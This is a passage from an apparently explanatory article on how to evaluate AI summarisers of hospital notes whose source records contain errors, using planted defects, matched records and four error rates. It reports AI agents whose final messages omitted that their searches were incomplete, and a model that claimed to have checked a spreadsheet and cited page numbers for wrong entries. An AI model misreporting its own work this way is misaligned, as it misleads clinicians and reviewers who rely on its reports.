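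That match should give her very little confidence. In the earlier example of a summary with seven false claims in 100, checking every claim against the notes would remove only the two invented ones, whether or not the summary included citations.

Regenerating the summary probably wouldn't help either. An invented claim may disappear from the new version, as the differences between Epic's regenerated summaries suggest, but an inherited error is likely to return because it is still in the notes. A doctor who treats agreement between the two versions as confirmation would then trust the error more.

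None of these experiments planted a false statement in the notes and then measured whether clinicians caught it in the summary. The results for abbreviations are the closest evidence, and they suggest doctors would miss many such errors. Doctors, like the models, would probably catch a false claim more often when it is medically odd than when it describes routine treatment.

Checking the drug log or asking the nurse would expose the heparin error, but both take time. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent a little over five minutes reviewing each chart. The doctor who takes over on day 7 has never met the patient, so she can't rely on memory and depends most on the summary.

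## How should an evaluation be built when the source cannot be trusted?

To measure inherited errors, an evaluation needs both test records whose errors the evaluators already know and evidence from outside the notes, such as the drug log. Researchers have built most of the necessary parts, mostly for other purposes, and evaluators can combine them in five steps. Before starting, they have to decide what counts as a good answer, because existing benchmarks define this differently.

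### Why two benchmarks score the same answer in opposite ways

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested whether AI agents can find every relevant item in a large collection. In one task, each item pairs a statement with a short passage, and the agent must list all the statements that their passages contradict. The prompt includes the rule "The passage is the source of truth", so a statement that is true today counts as incorrect if an out-of-date passage contradicts it, and the agent gets credit for listing it.

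In the test with a corrupted reference library, described earlier, a model that sided with a false article lost the point. Neither benchmark is mistaken. A faithfulness benchmark takes its answer key from the document, and a robustness benchmark takes its key from the world. The two keys agree as long as the document is right. When it is wrong, they are exact opposites. Suppose a model follows false documents on a share $q$ of the questions and gives the true answer on the rest. Its scores are then

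$$\text{faithfulness} = q, \qquad \text{robustness} = 1 - q$$

If a model follows the false document 80% of the time, the same answers score 80% on a benchmark that rewards following the document and 20% on one that rewards not following it. Training the model to raise either score will lower the other.

Stating the purpose of the task settles which key to use. An investigator and a doctor might ask different questions about the heparin:

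| Request | "Heparin continues" | "Heparin stopped on day 3" | "The notes have heparin continuing, but the log has no dose after day 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the notes say about heparin? | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Is the patient on heparin? | Wrong | Right, but hides the conflict | Right |

Flagging is right in both rows, but a benchmark that accepts only one short answer can't give credit for it. The purpose also has to appear in both the prompt and the scoring rules, as it does in *MExAS*. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the model answered for a different purpose. The steps below assume that the reader is the doctor who takes over on day 7, who needs to know what is true and where the notes differ from it.

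### Step 1: Audit the source

Evaluators first need to find out which statements in their test records are wrong. The most reliable way is for a person to check each statement against a reference standard, but this is slow. Grattan and colleagues, who used this method, considered 180 notes the most that one reviewer could feasibly check, which was only about 3% of the notes residents had written in the unit that year.

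Models can do some of this checking. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from 105 hospital notes. Trained annotators compared 8,042 items in the notes, such as drugs, measurements and examination findings, with the same patients' structured data tables. The tables didn't support 2,195 of the items, or 27%. The share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes. An item also counted as unsupported if the tables had no record of it, and tables can be incomplete too, so these percentages aren't error rates.

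Kwon and colleagues also wrote a program that splits a note into segments, works out the dates, picks out the items and looks each one up in the tables. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it correctly classified between 73% and 80% of the items, depending on the type of note. An earlier program using the same model correctly classified 28% to 49%. On newer records, whose tables include a log of administered drugs, the new program did only slightly worse.

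The program's score of about three-quarters counts consistent and inconsistent items together, so it doesn't show what share of the errors the program catches. In the physicians' notes, 84% of the items were consistent, so a program that found every item and called all of them consistent would score about 84% without catching any errors. An audit needs separate figures for the share of errors caught and the share of correct statements wrongly flagged.

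The program's most common mistake, whichever model it used, was to reach a conclusion before collecting enough evidence. It skips items it classifies as past or planned, because the tables mostly describe what happened during the current stay. This prevents many false alarms, but the program might never compare "Continue heparin" with the log, because it is an instruction in a plan.

### Finding errors from the note alone

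A model can also look for errors in a record without comparing it to other records. The best-known test of this is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), a set of 3,848 clinical texts that researchers used for a competition in 2024. Most are medical exam questions rewritten as notes, with either the right answer or a wrong one inserted. The other 488 are real hospital notes, and medical students planted an error in half of them.

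Scores from that period were modest. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* reports that when two systems from the competition judged whether a text contained an error, they were right 62% and 52% of the time. About half the texts contained one, so the second system did barely better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model Ben Abacha and colleagues tested, reached 70%, while two doctors reached 80% and 72% on part of the same test.

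OpenAI's o1-preview caught about 95% of the errors, more than either doctor, but its overall accuracy was only 67%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 62% of the correct texts.

Newer models do much better, although the closest recent test isn't identical. Zhang and colleagues combined some of MEDEC's texts with a larger number made the same way from other exam questions, and kept only errors about diagnoses, causes and organisms. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 divided the texts among copies of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and found 96.7% of the errors while wrongly flagging just under 4% of the correct texts.

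Even so, only 50.6% of the texts it flagged contained an error, because only 3.8% of all the texts did. If half had contained errors, as in MEDEC, 96% of the flags would have been correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. Opus had also instructed the smaller models to expect errors in about half the texts, which may have led them to flag too many. An audit should therefore test its detector on records with a realistic share of errors.

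The errors in these collections also differ from the heparin error. When the medical students altered a real note, they had to make each error contradict at least two other parts of it. The heparin line contradicts nothing in the other notes, so even a perfect score on MEDEC wouldn't show that a model could find the heparin error.

### Checking the checker

A model that audits a large record may not read all of it. In *MExAS*, two agents using OpenAI models mostly searched with rules they had written after looking at a small sample. In 184 of 200 runs on half-sized collections, their final messages left out the fact that the search was incomplete. A simple program that made a cheap model read every document found 81% of the relevant items, about the same as Opus 5.5, at less than a tenth of the cost. It also raised more false alarms, so a stronger model or a person would have to review its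 flags.

A model can also report that it has checked something when it apparently hasn't. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents and a spreadsheet of information that a researcher had extracted from them. The researchers had planted 39 errors in the spreadsheet and asked the model to compare it carefully with the documents, but the model found only two. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates and didn't notice that they had swapped whole columns and rows. It also cited page numbers where the information in many of the wrong entries supposedly appeared.

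The model dates from 2024, and the researchers deliberately used a simple method, putting five documents and several tasks in each prompt. A current model checking one statement at a time would probably do far better. But the feedback was fluent and included page numbers, so only the planted errors showed how badly the check had gone.

Evaluators can estimate how many errors a model misses in an audit by planting known errors in the records beforehand. Suppose they plant 20 errors, and the model finds 16 of them along with 60 real errors. If it finds real errors at the same 80% rate, the records contain about $60/0.8 = 75$ real errors, and it has missed about 15. Real errors are probably harder to spot than planted ones, so 15 is best treated as a minimum.

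### Step 2: Build matched records

An audited record shows what is wrong, but a summary of it doesn't show what the error changed. For that, the evaluators need two versions of the same record that differ in one defect, as in the earlier experiments with false documents and AI-written notes. Three kinds of defect cover most of the problems with copied notes:

| Defect | What the altered record contains | What to compare it with |
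|---|---|---|
| False statement | The day 4 note has "Heparin continues", newly written and wrong | The same note with "Heparin stopped on day 3" |
| Added copies | The false line also appears in the notes for days 5 and 6 | The record with the false line only once |
| Lapsed statement with a new date | The day 2 line "Continue heparin" also appears in the day 6 note | The record with that line only in the day 2 note |

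The drug log stays the same in every version. If the alteration adds text, the comparison version needs harmless text of the same length in the same place, so that length can't explain the result. If a model writes the false line, it should also reword the true line in the comparison version. Otherwise the summariser might react to a difference in style.

Careful editing doesn't remove every clue that a record has been altered. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) studied programs that compare a radiologist's report with scores from software that had analysed the image. In an early version of the test, which used reports with inserted errors, a model could do well by learning to recognise altered reports, without comparing them with the scores.

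They solved this by leaving the reports unaltered and combining them in groups of four. Applied to heparin, the design crosses two versions of the notes with two versions of the log:

| | Log: last dose on day 3 | Log: doses continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes: "Continue heparin"** | Conflict | Agreement |
| **Notes: "Heparin stopped on day 3"** | Agreement | Conflict |

A model that ignores the log must treat both boxes in a row the same way, so it gets one right and one wrong. The same applies to a model that ignores the notes. Either would score 50%, however good it was at recognising suspicious text. Cheng and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of groups in which a checker gets all four right. A keyword-based checker was right on 80.5% of single pairs but got all four right in only 56.5% of groups.

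The design tests whether a model detects a conflict, which it must do to flag one. It can't establish which record is true, so the evaluators have to decide separately what happened to the patient. In a constructed record, they can specify it.

Evaluators should also run the test with and without the log in the model's input. A low flag rate without the log is due to the system that chose the documents, not to the model.

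### Step 3: Label support and truth separately

The evaluators next label every claim in a summary for whether the documents support it and for whether it is true. Support needs two answers, because one document can support a claim that another contradicts. Suppose the model received both the notes and the log:

| Claim | Does a document support it? | Does a document contradict it? | Is it true? |
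|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin continues | Yes, the notes | Yes, the log | No |
| Heparin stopped on day 3 | Yes, the log | Yes, the notes | Yes |
| The notes and the log disagree about heparin | Yes, both together | No | Yes |
| Warfarin replaced heparin on day 5 | No | Yes, the notes | No |

If each claim had only a faithfulness label, the first two would get the same one. The last column shows how they differ, and only someone with the reference standard can fill it in.

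Labellers then assign each planted defect one of five outcomes: the summary repeats it, silently corrects it, flags it, omits it or invents something else. They shouldn't know which version of the record a summary came from, and they need rules for awkward cases before they start. For example, a summary might attribute the line to the day 6 note without any warning. One reasonable rule is to count this as repetition and mark it as attributed, so that anyone who disagrees can recalculate the result.

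Labellers should compare meanings rather than words. In MEDEC, one reference answer was "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", and several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. A score based on shared words penalises this correct answer. For this reason, *MedGuards* (2026), a system in which several models look for medical errors together, includes a score that accounts for medical terminology. Kwon and colleagues scored their results twice, once strictly and once accepting any clinically reasonable equivalent. Strict scoring lowered Gemini's share of correctly classified items by six to eight points, so researchers should specify which kind of scoring they used when they publish results.

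### Step 4: Calculate four rates

The labels produce four rates. An error counts as inherited only if the model makes the false claim from the defective record and not from the clean one:

$$\text{Inheritance rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with the false claim only in the defective version's summary}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{Flag rate} = \frac{\text{planted defects that the summary flags}}{\text{all planted defects}}$$

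$$\text{Silent-correction rate} = \frac{\text{planted defects that the summary silently corrects}}{\text{all planted defects}}$$

$$\text{False-flag rate} = \frac{\text{clean versions whose correct statement the summary flags}}{\text{all clean versions}}$$

Suppose a hospital tests a summariser on 200 matched records, each with a clean version and a version containing one defect. The log is always in the input. For simplicity, suppose every defect concerns a drug that has been stopped, and that the invented results are as follows:

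| What the summary does | Defective versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| States that the drug continues | 92 | 4 |
| States that it was stopped, without comment | 18 | 144 |
| Flags the statement in the notes | 46 | 10 |
| Omits the drug | 38 | 40 |
| Invents something else | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The second row means something different in each column, because the sentence "The drug was stopped" faithfully reports the notes when they are right, but when they are wrong it corrects them without telling the reader.

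In four pairs, the model wrote that the drug continued even when the notes recorded that it was stopped. If it made the same claim from the defective versions of those four records, the defect can't have caused those four errors, which probably reflect the model's default prediction for such patients. Excluding them leaves 88 inherited errors, an inheritance rate of $88/200 = 44\%$.

An approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ records is

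$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the inheritance rate, this gives $0.44 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56/200}$, or 44% plus or minus 7 points.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | 88/200 | 44% | 37% to 51% |
| Flag | 46/200 | 23% | 17% to 29% |
| Silent correction | 18/200 | 9% | 5% to 13% |
| False flag | 10/200 | 5% | 2% to 8% |

Halving the width of these intervals would take four times as many records. The formula also assumes that the records are independent. If several come from one patient, or the hospital generates several summaries of each record, the evaluators should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related records, as Cheng and colleagues did. Even in the fairly large study by Liu and colleagues, the 24.6% rate at which the main model repeated related diagnoses has a wide interval, from 16.8% to 32.4%.

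None of the four rates is enough without the others. A model could reduce its inheritance rate to zero by never mentioning drugs, so the evaluators should publish the omissions too. In the invented test, the summaries of 162 defective versions mention the drug, and 54% of those mentions are inherited errors.

A high flag rate can be just as misleading. Before Cheng and colleagues trained their small model for the task, it flagged 85% of the conflicting pairs but also 80% of the consistent ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

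The false-flag rate of 5% seems low, and 46 of the 56 flags in the invented test point to a real defect. But half the records in that test are defective by design. If only 6% of statements were wrong, as on the filmed ward rounds, the same rates would make fewer than one flag in four correct:

$$\frac{0.23 \times 0.06}{0.23 \times 0.06 + 0.05 \times 0.94} \approx 23\%$$

The hospital should report this figure for its own estimated error rate, because it describes what doctors will actually see.

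### Step 5: Report by type of defect and by harm

An inheritance rate of 44% could conceal very different results for different defects. The same 88 inherited errors might break down like this:

| Defect | Records | Inherited | Flagged | Silently corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, once | 70 | 21 (30%) | 24 (34%) | 10 (14%) |
| False statement with added copies | 60 | 27 (45%) | 14 (23%) | 5 (8%) |
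| Lapsed statement with a new date | 70 | 40 (57%) | 8 (11%) | 3 (4%) |

With these numbers, the hospital should first work on dates, for example by showing the model when each line was originally written. It couldn't tell this from the average. The intervals are wider for each type, but those for single false statements (19% to 41%) and lapsed statements (46% to 69%) still don't overlap. The middle row doesn't show that copying made matters worse, because it covers different records. To test that, the hospital has to compare each copied version with the single-copy version of the same record.

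The overall rate also depends on how many defects of each type the evaluators planted. If the hospital's audit found three single false statements for every lapsed statement, a better estimate of the rate for its real notes would be $0.75 \times 30\% + 0.25 \times 57\%$, or about 37%.

Severity needs the same treatment. Clinicians should rate how much harm each defect could do before anyone sees the summaries, so that the results can't influence the ratings. Suppose they rate 40 of the 200 defects as potentially serious, and the hospital compares two summarisers:

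| | All defects inherited | Serious defects inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser A | 88 of 200 (44%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Summariser B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |

B has the better average but passes on more than twice as many errors that could seriously hurt someone, so few hospitals would want it. A single weighted score could combine harm and frequency, but would hide a judgement about how many trivial errors equal one serious error. Publishing both columns lets each hospital make that judgement.

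### Planted errors or real ones?

Evaluators who plant errors in the records know the truth, have a clean version for comparison, and can plant as many errors as they need. But planted errors may differ from real ones in ways that affect the result. They may be too easy, like those that Cheng and colleagues first inserted into X-ray reports. Some may not be errors at all, as with many of the diagnoses that Liu and colleagues inserted, so a clinician should review planted errors before the test.

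Real errors avoid both problems, but they take a lot of work to find, and there is no error-free version of the record to compare them with. Some types are also much more common than others. The 521 errors that Grattan and colleagues found included 86 in a routine safety checklist and only 58 that were out of date, so a test built from them would cover checklist errors well but outdated statements poorly.

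Evaluators can combine the two approaches by taking a real error found in the audit and correcting it to make the clean version. The defective record is then genuine, and any artificial wording is in the clean version, which serves as the control. This still requires an expensive audit, and a model might react to the edited sentence, but it avoids the objection that nobody would have made such a mistake. A hospital could build most of its test from planted errors and perhaps a quarter from real ones, then check whether the rates are similar. If they differ a lot, it should rely on the results from the real errors and change how it plants the others.

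None of the three planted defects is an omission, although omissions were the most common errors in the audited intensive-care notes. Evaluators can create an omission by deleting a true statement from the notes while leaving it in another record. Because this adds no false statement for the summary to repeat, they would measure how often the summary recovers the missing fact.

### How much expert time it takes

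Labelling every claim is the most time-consuming part. The clinicians in the VeriFact study needed about 2.4 minutes per label. The invented test produces 400 summaries. If each summary contained 60 claims, roughly the average for Epic's hospital summaries, and two clinicians each labelled every claim, they would need about 1,950 hours in total. If they labelled only the claim about the planted defect in each summary, they would need about 32 hours.

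That difference is a strong practical reason to plant errors. The clinicians need to do only the shorter job to measure the four rates. To find out how many other false claims the summaries contain, they can label every claim in a small random sample, which would take about 195 hours for 20 pairs of summaries.

An LLM judge can reduce the work further, but only if clinicians check it separately for each type of error. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines from mental health records, compared a judge with human reviewers on 52 notes. The reviewers found 608 errors about time and the judge found 602, but many of these were different errors. The reviewers identified 175 cases in which the timeline was too specific about when something applied, mostly for drugs taken before admission, and the judge missed 169 of them. Its total was similar because it flagged other errors that the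 reviewers hadn't marked, many of them borderline disputes about date ranges.

Judges can be reliable on narrower questions. Kwon and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels in over 99% of sampled cases when deciding whether an answer exactly matched the reference, and in about 95% when deciding whether a different answer was clinically reasonable. Deciding whether a summary repeats or flags a known false line is closer to the first task, because the judge already has the answer.

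A sensible approach would be for a judge to label all 400 summaries, while clinicians label every summary involving a serious defect and a random sample of the rest from each defect type. With 40 serious defects, the clinicians would label 80 summaries plus the sample. If the judge disagrees with the clinicians on one type of defect, the clinicians should label all the summaries of that type.
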